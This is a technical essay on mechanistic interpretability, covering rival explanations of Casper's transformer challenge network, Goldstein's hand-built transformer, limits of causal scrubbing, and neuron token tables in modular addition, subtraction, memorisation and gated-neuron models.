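Casper declared the transformer challenge solved, "just with an asterisk", because the rule was still missing. He still gave Heimersheim and Hobbhahn the win because he found their solution thorough and saw little room for improvement.

Many people hope that trained networks contain programs that careful work can recover. Casper calls this program induction and suspects that researchers believe in it partly because they pick tasks where it happens. This network seemed to interpolate instead, so he counted it as evidence against that hope. He also saw it as a setback for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying what a network has learned, because a good explanation of this network had not revealed the rule behind its data.

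The missing rule is weaker evidence of interpolation than it looks, because the labels don't determine the rule. Before step 3, a pair's score is 3, 1, 0 or −2. Step 3 adds 0 if the row's remainder is 5 and 1 if it is 6. Either way, the score ends below zero only if it started at −2, and it never falls low enough for step 4 to apply. So remainders 5 and 6 always give the same labels, and a similar check shows that 2 and 3 do too. Rows 102 and 103, with remainders 6 and 5, follow the same pattern, as do rows 97 and 98, with remainders 3 and 2. A program that treated every 6 as a 5 would produce the same 12,769 labels, so even a network that had learned a program need not have learned Casper's.

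In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Goldstein argued that the network does contain the "interesting, coherent internal algorithm" that Casper had found missing. Casper replied that the case was compelling. He had asked why the network's errors cluster at the curved boundaries when it handles the irregular bars so well, and he thought Goldstein's analysis of rows came a little closer to answering this. He didn't withdraw his praise for the earlier solution, and he called the difference between the two solutions an interesting case study.

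Goldstein was more critical of the earlier solution. At first he thought it was missing some things and might even be mostly wrong, although he suspected that few people would agree. After an email exchange with Hobbhahn, he also suggested that interpolation and a coherent algorithm are compatible. The network could paint rows as he described and still find the cutoffs approximately, by pattern matching. He had hoped for tables that rose or fell more cleanly, which would have made the pattern-matching explanation unnecessary.

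If he is right about that, the two accounts differ much less. In both, the network stores something for each row and may estimate the switches from nearby examples.

### A transformer built by hand

To test whether his mechanism could work, Goldstein set the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand over a weekend in July 2023. The model has 26 neurons and a residual stream of 30 numbers. One of those numbers holds y, 26 hold values that depend on x, and the other three mark positions. Two attention heads copy the values for x and y to the last position. There, 24 of the neurons each compare y with one stored cutoff, and the other two handle rows that are all 1 or all 0.

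For row 40, the stored cutoff is 64.5, and two neurons are active. One computes ReLU(y − 64.5) and pushes the output toward 1, and the other computes ReLU(64.5 − y) and pushes it toward 0.

| y | y − 64.5 | Activation of the neuron voting for 1 | Activation of the neuron voting for 0 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64.5 | 0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| 64 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
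| 112 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 1 |

A neuron that is not used in a row gets a cutoff at which it never fires. This can be 200 for a neuron that fires to the right of its cutoff, since y − 200 is always negative, and 0 for one that fires to the left.

There are 24 comparing neurons because each of the three boundaries needs eight, one for each combination of three properties. A neuron can push the output toward 1 or 0, fire to the left or right of its cutoff, and cover a stretch that ends at the edge of the grid or at another switch. Goldstein calls these last two cases "wall" and "center". He hadn't planned to separate them, and his first version mislabeled some pairs because it treated them as the same.

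Row 21 shows the problem. Its label is 1 from y = 5 to y = 52 and 0 elsewhere. The center neuron for label 1 starts firing at the first switch, and its activation keeps growing after the second, reaching 48.5 at y = 53. The wall neuron that should make the label 0 there has only just started firing, with an activation of 0.5. Goldstein solved this by giving wall neurons an output weight of 1,000 and center neurons 10, so at y = 53 the wall neuron contributes 500 to label 0 and the center neuron contributes 485 to label 1.

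That factor of 100 is barely enough. If two consecutive switches were 50 columns apart, the votes just past the second switch would be 500 to 505 and the label would be wrong. The widest gap under Casper's rule is 48 columns, and the finished network labels every pair correctly.

This shows that a very small network, with one attention layer and one layer of ReLU neurons, can carry out such a mechanism. But it is little evidence of how Casper's network works, because Goldstein calculated the cutoffs from the rule and not from the trained weights. His network would have come out the same if Casper's had worked in a completely different way. He admitted that he could have come up with a plausible algorithm that wasn't the real one. His design also differs from the painting account because it uses neurons that vote for 1 on the left, while the painting account relies mainly on neurons that vote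 for 1 across the whole row.

Casper lists three ways to evaluate interpretability tools: using them to make new predictions about a system, to control it by changing its parameters, or to replace it with a simpler, reverse-engineered version. Goldstein's hand-built network resembles the third, but it replaces the trained network only in the sense that both solve the same task. A replacement that used the trained network's mechanism should also make most of the trained network's roughly 180 errors, but Goldstein's makes none.

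### Comparing the built and trained networks

Goldstein compared the two networks internally. He trained a linear probe to predict the trained network's label from its residual stream just before the MLP, and trained equivalent probes on his own network.

| Network | Labels the probe predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| Casper's trained network | 85.2% |
| Hand-built network | 75.5% |
| Hand-built network, revised | 84.0% |

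He took the low score for his first version as a sign that its embeddings didn't match the trained network's. In the revised version, he changed the attention layer so that it subtracts y from some of the x values before they reach the MLP. He thought 84.0% was close enough for a residual stream of 30 numbers instead of 128. Still, the experiments left him slightly less confident, and he concluded that the trained network's embeddings were probably harder to interpret than he had proposed.

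However, the improvement from 75.5% to 84.0% can't come from the vectors. Suppose a probe on the revised network gives weight 3 to a number that is now "cutoff minus y". A probe on the original network can do the same by giving weight 3 to the cutoff and lowering its weight on y by 3. Every probe on the revised network has such an equivalent on the original, so the best probe on the original must score at least 84.0%, as long as both versions give the same labels. Most of the mismatch that worried Goldstein was therefore not real. The 75.5% probably reflects how he fitted the probe, for example with a penalty on large weights or too few training steps.

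A close match wouldn't have been strong evidence in his favor either, because very different sets of vectors can give a linear probe the same score. All three probes were also scored on their own training pairs.

Goldstein also tested his explanation for the trained network's errors near the curved boundaries, which is that the network never learns to count properly in y. He added random noise to the y values in his own network, and in the picture of its labels, the errors again gathered near the boundaries. He called the comparison "unscientific" and the result a mixed bag, since many of the errors looked similar to the trained network's but those in one area clearly didn't.

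The location of these errors doesn't distinguish his explanation from noise caused by varying attention, because almost any small disturbance changes labels mainly near a switch.

The details of the hand-built network offer a better test. In row 21, the votes at y = 53 are so close that lowering the entry for 53 by 0.02 changes the label to 1, whereas in row 40 the entry for 65 has to fall by at least 0.5 before its label changes. Noise should therefore cause more errors in rows that switch twice, which is also where Goldstein found that the trained network makes more mistakes. These errors should mostly make the middle stretch too wide, because the votes are close immediately outside it but not immediately inside it. If the trained network's middle stretches are too narrow as often as they are too wide, it doesn't share this weakness, and the higher error rate in rows that switch twice has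 some other cause.

### Did causal scrubbing pass a wrong account?

Goldstein ended his post by questioning causal scrubbing, which he had seen people describe as the gold standard for checking an explanation. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account had done well on that test. He wrote that if his own account is right and theirs is wrong, causal scrubbing seems to have failed.

Redwood Research had warned that a wrong explanation can pass causal scrubbing, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) shows how this happens in artificial examples with known answers. The main cause was that the swaps improved the model's performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, so the average hardly changed.

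Cancellation can't explain much here, though. If Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured accuracy against the true labels, the swaps could have hidden some damage by correcting the network's errors. But the network gets only 1.4% of pairs wrong, so cancellation can have raised the full network's 94.1% by at most 1.4 points. If they measured agreement with the unmodified network, cancellation can't have raised the score at all, because every changed label counts as an error.

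The hypothesis's level of detail matters more. A comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that produce the same output through different steps. Causal scrubbing can distinguish them if the hypothesis specifies enough of those steps. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's hypothesis doesn't specify any steps inside the MLP, so their test could not confirm or contradict anything Goldstein says about individual neurons.

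Goldstein's account could go through the same test. If neuron 877 responds to how far y lies to the right of a row's cutoff, then its activations on (97, 60) and (98, 59) should be interchangeable, because both pairs are 24.5 columns past their row's cutoff. One could make many such swaps at once, for every neuron in a family, and count how many labels change. Goldstein reports no such test, so the earlier account has passed a stricter test than his has.

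Tests that measure only the output can also favor the less accurate of two descriptions. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) compares two descriptions of the neurons in a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the task of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. One description uses decision trees and the other uses simpler rules. The trees were wrong about the network's internal state in about 18% of cases and the simpler rules in about 31%. But when each description replaced the real neurons, the trees changed the network's answer in 1.3% of cases and the simpler rules in only 0.3%.

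### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts may both be right, although Goldstein's argument about scrubbing assumes that at most one is. The score used earlier to illustrate the AND gate was a constant minus one ReLU term for each filter. In Goldstein's terms, the constant is a vote for 1 in every row, and the two ReLU terms are neurons that vote for 0. Filter β's total rises with y, so its neuron fires on the left, making it a left-0 neuron. If filter α's total falls with y, its neuron is a right-0 neuron. The AND gate would then be the same computation as three of Goldstein's four painting operations.

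That leaves the right-1 neurons. With rising and falling lists like these, each row's 1s form a single unbroken stretch, because each filter removes pairs from one end only, but row 19 has two stretches. The difference is real but affects few pairs, since the first stretch in rows like 19 is only a few columns wide.

The accounts also make a joint prediction about token tables. This is an inference from the two accounts, and neither Goldstein nor Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reports checking it. Suppose that only the directions α and β matter to the MLP. A neuron's pre-activation is then a constant plus A times the α total plus B times the β total, where A and B depend on the neuron's input weights. Each total is a number for x plus a number for y, so apart from constants the neuron's tables are

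f(x) = A · α_x(x) + B · β_x(x)

g(y) = A · α_y(y) + B · β_y(y)

Here α_x, α_y, β_x and β_y are Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's four lists. All 1,024 neurons would have to build their tables from these lists, each using the same A and B for x as for y. Goldstein's neurons would then be different mixtures of the same two filters.

Goldstein's results for his four neurons are at least compatible with this. Neuron 397's tables for x and y are both roughly the reverse of neuron 877's, as they would be if 397 had the same A and B with the signs flipped. Neuron 78 allows a more demanding check. Its table for y is nearly flat, so the neuron would have to be a mixture of 877 and 632 in which the two rising tables for y cancel. The same mixture should then reproduce 78's table for x without further adjustment.

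To check all the neurons at once, one could center each neuron's tables, join them into a list of 226 numbers, and count how many basic lists are needed to build all 1,024 neurons' lists. If only two directions matter, two basic lists should be nearly enough. With fixed attention, as many as 128 could be needed. The scrubbing results suggest that three may be a better guess than two, because leaving a third direction unchanged raised the full network's score by about two points.

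But a direction can change the tables a lot while hardly affecting the labels. A more informative test would repeat the swaps in the other 126 directions and record how often each neuron's pre-activation changes sign. If the signs rarely changed, the two accounts would be describing one computation at different levels. If many neurons changed sign while the labels stayed the same, their errors would be canceling in the final vote, and the AND gate would describe the labels well but the neurons poorly.

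### When several explanations fit

Later work suggests that two explanations of one network can easily both pass the tests. Besides searching for sub-networks, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for places where a network might carry it out. They scored each match by swapping internal values between inputs, much as causal scrubbing does. They tried two algorithms on the exclusive-or network, and each had perfect matches, 159 in total.

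Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations for larger networks. When they started from sub-networks, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. No network had exactly one valid explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Casper's network has 1,024 neurons and performs a single task, so by this pattern it should have a great many valid explanations.

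Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. The two accounts of Casper's network don't clearly meet this definition, because they simplify it in different ways. One fixes attention and keeps two directions, and the other keeps four neurons with their real activations. Méloux and colleagues also point out that having several valid explanations may be no problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats it as more of a problem, because someone who wants to repair a network has to know which part causes the fault, and current methods offer no principled way to choose between candidate explanations.

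Simplicity doesn't decide between the two explanations either. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities and should also uncover a network's internal structures. The second requirement is essential here. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account uses about 450 numbers and matches the full network's label on 91.5% of pairs. A plain table of each row's correct pattern and cutoffs uses fewer than 250 numbers and matches it on 98.6%, but the table describes Casper's rule rather than how the network works.

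In a closely related case, two rival explanations turned out to be parts of a third. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues had argued that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued that the neurons respond to particular sets of reorderings, such as those that send a given object to a given place. Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described the neurons' weights correctly, but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

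Wu and colleagues also took a network where the sets-of-reorderings account could not hold and repeated the interventions earlier used to support that account. The results again seemed to support it. They concluded that such interventions may refute an explanation but are weaker at confirming one.

As a stronger positive test, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network faster than running every input would. Over 100 networks, running every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. The program based on sets of reorderings guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat that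 as a refutation, since a loose proof can fail even when its explanation is partly right.

A compact proof for Casper's network could start from the painting account. It would check each row only in the columns next to its cutoffs, then show that the votes can't change sign anywhere else in the row. This would require limits on how much attention varies and on how far the tables for y stray from a steady rise or fall. Either limit could be too loose for the proof to guarantee anything, even if the account is broadly right.

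## Pair-by-pair neuron reading on other tasks, 2023 to 2026

The irregular rows in Casper's rule make token tables hard to read. Other researchers have read neurons in much the same way, by working out what each token adds to a neuron's pre-activation, though most don't use the term "extended embedding". Their tasks include arithmetic, which has far more structure than Casper's rule, and memorizing random labels, which has none.

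### Cosine tables in modular addition

Adding modulo a prime p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse engineered a one-layer transformer trained on this task. They found that the network places its inputs on circles and adds them as angles. Most later work on the task builds on this paper.

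A neuron in such a network computes something close to

ReLU(cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ′))

where a and b are the two numbers. The constant k is 2πj/p, where the whole number j is the neuron's frequency, and the phases φ and φ′ shift the waves sideways. The neuron's token table for a is therefore a cosine wave, and so is its table for b. Apart from its height, a table with 59 entries comes down to a frequency and a phase. A cosine also averages to zero over the p tokens, so these tables are already centered.

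Simpler networks don't need the matrix multiplication. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trains a single layer of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97. The network has one input for each possible value of a and one for each possible value of b, so a neuron's input weights are its token tables.

A single neuron cannot recognize an answer because its pre-activation is additive. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) sum to 3, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) do not. An additive pre-activation cannot separate this exclusive-or pattern, so the network has to combine several neurons.

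Five neurons are enough for p = 5. Let each have frequency 1, so that k is 72°, and the same phase for a as for b. For the pair (1, 2), they compute:

| Phase | Entry for a = 1 | Entry for b = 2 | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 72° | −0.81 | −0.81 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 216° | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 288° | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

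Each neuron also needs an output weight for every possible answer q. If that weight is cos(kq + 2φ), the scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.65, −0.65, 0.25, 0.81 and 0.25, so the network answers 3. The same five neurons get all 25 pairs right.

### What the ReLU layer does with the waves

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained that step in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained one-layer transformers with 512 neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, and fixed the attention at one half on each number throughout training. Token tables are therefore exact in these networks, apart from a small constant. Both numbers also pass through the same matrices with the same weight, so every neuron has the same table for a as for b. This isn't a limitation here, because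 a + b = b + a.

When the two phases are equal, a standard identity turns the sum of the waves into a product:

cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ) = 2 cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first cosine on the right is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The second contains a + b, but at half the angle needed for the answer.

The ReLU supplies the doubling. It can be written as ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and the absolute value of a cosine repeats twice per turn, so it contains a wave of double the frequency. Output weights of the form cos(kq + 2φ) pick that wave out when the network adds up its neurons. With infinitely many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π:

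∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kq + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − q))

The right-hand side is largest when q is the correct answer. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, one per neuron. A neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position, and the size of its weights determines the width.

The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the pre-activation, and the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The sum over neurons differs from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used their explanation to derive upper limits on this error without running every pair, but those limits, at 48% to 70%, are far above the actual error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the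 network places its rectangles.

The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and in 78 of those the doubled phases fitted well at every frequency. Yip and colleagues also checked whether the phases were evenly spread, which they took to mean that the gaps between neighbouring phases had a standard deviation smaller than their mean. Of the 100 networks, 54 met this criterion. It is a weak test, because the gaps between points placed at random on a circle have a standard deviation about equal to their mean.

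*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if φ and φ′ are random and independent and the output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. On average, each neuron then adds about 0.14 × cos(k(a + b − q)) to the score for q. So the trained networks probably don't need carefully spaced phases.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) directly tests the role of the absolute value by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stays perfect with |z|, z² or z⁴, and drops to nearly zero with z or z³. The functions that work treat z and −z alike, as the |z|/2 part of the ReLU does. The token tables are the same in every version, so they alone could not have shown which functions would work.

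The small irregularities in the tables also turned out to matter. The factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| makes the score weak when a and b are about half a cycle apart. If that were the whole mechanism, the scores should follow |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − q)). That formula explains 86% of their variation, whereas cos(k(a + b − q)) alone explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a faint second wave in the token tables with twice the main frequency. It contributes

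−(π/2) cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − q))

to the integral before scaling, which favors the correct answer in exactly the cases where the main wave is weak. Anyone who had smoothed the tables to a single cosine would have removed this correction. Goldstein's tables are much rougher, and some of what looks like noise in them could also be useful to the network.

### One algorithm for all of these networks?

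In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks learn modular addition in two ways. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies its inputs to obtain the angle of a + b. In the "pizza" algorithm, which Yip and colleagues studied, the network averages the two points on the circle, and the MLP doubles the resulting angle. Networks seemed more likely to use the clock when attention was learned and the pizza when it was constant.

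McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that both are versions of one algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer.

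To see how, one has to reorder the tokens, much as Goldstein sorted the rows before reading a table for x. A wave of frequency 12 modulo 59 advances by about 73° from each number to the next, so its table looks jagged. Moving five numbers ahead advances the wave by a net 1/59 of a turn, because 5 × 12 is 60, which is 1 modulo 59. The table therefore becomes one smooth wave when its entries are read in the order 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on.

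For a fixed b, the neuron fires on all values of a, on none, or on an unbroken run of them in this new order. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. The run is always centered on the peak of the wave and only its length changes with b, so the runs are nested, as they must be when the pre-activation is additive.

Each frequency leaves several answers plausible, and combining frequencies separates them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for modulus p = 59, five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer more than 0.5 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 5. Doubling the modulus would add only about 0.6 to the required number. In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies closely follows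 a logarithmic curve. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about p/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

They also replaced neurons with fitted cosine waves, and the networks stayed as accurate as before across many architectures and training settings. This is the strongest evidence here for reading neurons through their tables, because it tests whether the simplified tables can replace the neurons. The claim about a single algorithm is less informative, because any neuron with cosine tables fires on approximate cosets. That description covers both clock and pizza partly because it leaves out how the MLP combines the waves.

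In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared networks with constant attention to networks with learned attention. They grouped neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group's pre-activations over all input pairs. In both kinds of network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs formed the same disc.

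If the phases are equal, there should be two directions, because every table of a given frequency is then a mixture of two lists, cos(kx) and sin(kx), with the same mixture for a as for b. The two accounts of Casper's network would be consistent only if it had a similar structure.

Nanda and colleagues fitted neurons with terms that multiply a and b, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that a sum of two waves fits every first-layer neuron, whether attention is constant or learned. So attention can vary with the input without spoiling the token tables, although it does spoil them in Casper's network.

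Training may not produce such clean tables. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues find that extra frequencies become less common as layers get wider.

### Straight-line tables in subtraction

A small transformer trained on two-digit subtraction has even simpler tables. For a problem a − b, such as 46 − 16, it has to output the sign of the answer, then the number. The sign is plus if a is at least b, and minus otherwise.

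Many of its 512 neurons have a pre-activation that is close to a straight line in a − b. Neuron 17, for example, computes roughly

−0.024 (a − b) + 0.126

so its table for a falls steadily, its table for b rises steadily, and c is 0.126. The pre-activation crosses zero where a exceeds b by 5.25. The neuron therefore fires for (45, 40), where the sign should be plus, but not for (46, 40). As with Goldstein's neuron 877, its cutoff overshoots the boundary by a few columns. This is harmless because plus starts well ahead. With the information about a and b removed, the score is about 18.6 for plus and 6.2 for minus, and the neurons only have to overcome that lead when b is clearly larger.

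Replacing every neuron's pre-activation with its best straight-line fit lowers accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 97.93%, so errors rise by more than a third, though from a low level. Casper's network loses much more accuracy when fixed attention makes its pre-activations additive, even though its tables can then take any shape. Subtraction is easier because the sign depends on a single comparison of a with b.

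The straight lines explain only part of what the neurons do. In neuron 17's table from one attention head, a line explains 97% of the variation, but in its table from another head, a line explains only 53%, because the values also contain a wave. The network also has neurons with purely wavy tables, which probably help it produce the digits. The replacement test scored only the sign, so it would not have detected any damage to the digits.

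### Tables for random facts

Tasks with no rule to find are at the other extreme. In a 2026 experiment, one-layer transformers with some parts switched off had to memorize facts, each pairing two random tokens with a random label. The experiment measured how many facts each network could learn without error.

The MLP mattered most, and attention contributed surprisingly little. The models combined the two tokens through learned attention, constant attention, or a plain sum in which each position has its own embedding table. The plain sum did at least as well as either kind of attention. Learned attention can imitate constant attention, so its worse results must come from difficulties in training. These results fit Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's guess that a network with constant attention could do Casper's task almost as well.

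Without the parts that made little difference, such a network computes

score for label q = Σᵢ uᵢ(q) ReLU(fᵢ(x) + gᵢ(y))

where i runs over the neurons and uᵢ(q) is neuron i's output weight for that label. Everything the network knows is in its token tables and output weights. The tables are exact, and they predict without error where every neuron fires.

The tables of a trained network don't explain how it stores its facts. One way to test whether we understand this is to write the weights by hand. In the hand-coded version, each label has several neurons, whose tables are chosen so that none of them fires on any fact with that label. These neurons have negative output weights for their label, so the right label scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons fires.

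A label may need more than one neuron even if it has only two facts. Suppose (1, 1) and (2, 2) have label A, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) have label B. A neuron that is silent on both A pairs can fire on at most one of the B pairs, for the same reason that it can't compute exclusive-or. Two neurons solve the problem:

| Neuron | f(1) | f(2) | g(1) | g(2) | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
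| second | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (2, 1) |

At 90% accuracy, the hand-coded networks hold about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks of the same size. Training only the output weights reduces this factor to about 3.5. Capacity grows with network size at the same rate in all three cases, so the construction captures something about the problem. But the trained networks seem to store facts as patterns of active neurons instead of silent ones, which suggests they use a different method.

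With random labels, a token table can show which tokens push a neuron towards firing, but there is no reason for those tokens to have anything else in common. Goldstein could sort his rows by the boundaries that cross them, but with random labels we can only group tokens by the facts themselves. A description of the tables in those terms may be no shorter than the list of facts.

Earlier work on a task even closer to Casper's was equally discouraging. Around the end of 2023, researchers studied networks with one or two MLP layers that map pairs of integers to random binary labels. Although they had all the data and could generate as much as they liked, they found neither sparse groups of important neurons nor meaningful intermediate results. They left the experiments out of their write-up because the results were all negative, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

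Networks like these could also serve as a control for Goldstein's masks, because any trend in their tables would come from chance or from fitting individual facts.

### Larger vocabularies and deeper layers

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, nearly 200,000 times as many as in Casper's network. With three tokens, there are about 127 trillion combinations. The token tables grow much more slowly. A neuron that reads two positions would have about 100,000 entries in its two tables, which are easy to compute, but checking them against the exact pair grid for every neuron becomes impractical.

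Depth causes a different problem because, after one MLP, the residual stream contains terms such as ReLU(c + f(x) + g(y)), which are not additive in x and y. A neuron in the next MLP combines many of these terms, so its pre-activation can depend on particular token pairs in a way that no sum of two token tables can reproduce.

Researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They compared a neuron's response to a name such as Michael Jordan with its response to names that share only half of it, such as Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. This is essentially the additivity test on four cells of a pair grid. The neurons that contributed directly to the answer already responded to particular combinations of first and last names before their own activation function, so earlier layers had done some of the combining.

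Neurons in later layers can evidently remain additive on a suitable task, but one has to compute the grid to find out. McCracken and colleagues could fit neurons in every layer of their plain MLPs with sums of waves in a and b, and the networks kept their perfect accuracy. In transformers this worked well only in the first layer, and later neurons also needed waves in a + b. *Assign and Add* (2026) shows one second-layer neuron whose pre-activations over all operand pairs almost perfectly match the sum of two waves expected for frequency 11.

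### Neurons with two thresholds

Many recent language models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, don't use ReLU neurons at all. Their neurons have two sets of input weights, and the activation is

Swish(gate) × in

where "gate" and "in" are two separate pre-activations, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. (Gemma uses a similar function instead of Swish.) Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that either pre-activation can be positive or negative, so there are four cases to examine instead of one threshold.

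The nesting rule does not hold for a gated neuron, even if both pre-activations are additive. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and the gate and in pre-activations both equal x − y. The activation is zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1), about 0.73 for (1, 0) and about 0.27 for (0, 1). This single neuron computes exclusive-or, which no ReLU neuron with additive input can do. A reader would need two pairs of token tables and would have to work out how their signs combine.

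Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose weights were misleading. Its gate and in weights are very similar, so the two pre-activations should usually have the same sign and give a positive activation. However, on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate pre-activation was positive and the in pre-activation was negative 67.7% of the time, which gives a negative activation.

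The weights helped when both pre-activations were negative. Both sets of input weights point away from the word "again", and the neuron's output favors it. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both pre-activations can be negative, which makes their product positive, so the neuron strengthens the word. In the strongest examples in this group, "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". But this case made up only 17.3% of the total, and the weights didn't show how rare it would be.

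### Large entries that do nothing useful

Token tables can also mislead in a network with ordinary ReLU neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer that resembles Casper's in several ways. It has 1,024 ReLU neurons, four attention heads and no normalization. But it predicts text, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

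Turner, Wu and Batson multiplied the matrices along each path to get "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one part of the model on another. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which is trained to imitate the layer using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than the layer's neurons. The virtual weights from tokens to a feature play the same role as a token table.

Their simplest example involves no MLP. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. They call such weights interference weights and attribute them to the model fitting many connections through a small residual stream.

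This is plausible because a feature that reads the residual stream through 256 weights has too few weights for training to set its entries for all 4,096 tokens independently. In Casper's network, a neuron has 128 input weights and 113 possible first tokens, so the table for x alone can in principle hold any values. The tables for x and y together have 226 entries, so some interference is possible, but much less. Every pair is also a real input in Casper's network, so an entry can't survive merely because its token never appears in the relevant context.

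The Transformer Circuits Thread study finds the weights that matter by measuring their effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions over real text, and its helpfulness is how much removing it worsens those predictions on average. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh its effect. "E" rises to second place when ranked by effectiveness.

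Raw weight size is sometimes a useful guide. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights are for characters and punctuation that make sense. But for a feature that fires on line breaks, the table is badly misleading. The entry for the newline token is only weakly positive and far down the list, while the most negative entries are for other whitespace tokens. The largest positive entries are for positions in the text, but what attention brings from those same positions nearly cancels them.

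The feature fires because attention brings evidence that the text is computer code. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this evidence, but the negative entries stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. The feature can therefore fire on newlines without a large entry for the newline token. The position entries hardly vary once the two paths are added together, so they belong with the constant c. Without the rest of the pre-activation, the table would have suggested that the feature responds to position.

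Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (its average loss at the end of training was about 3.33). Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were also overwhelmingly helpful. But multiplying out the matrices turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Tens of percent of these seem to be helpful, which would leave tens of millions to explain. The researchers suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description, and that better ways of ranking these weights would not help much.
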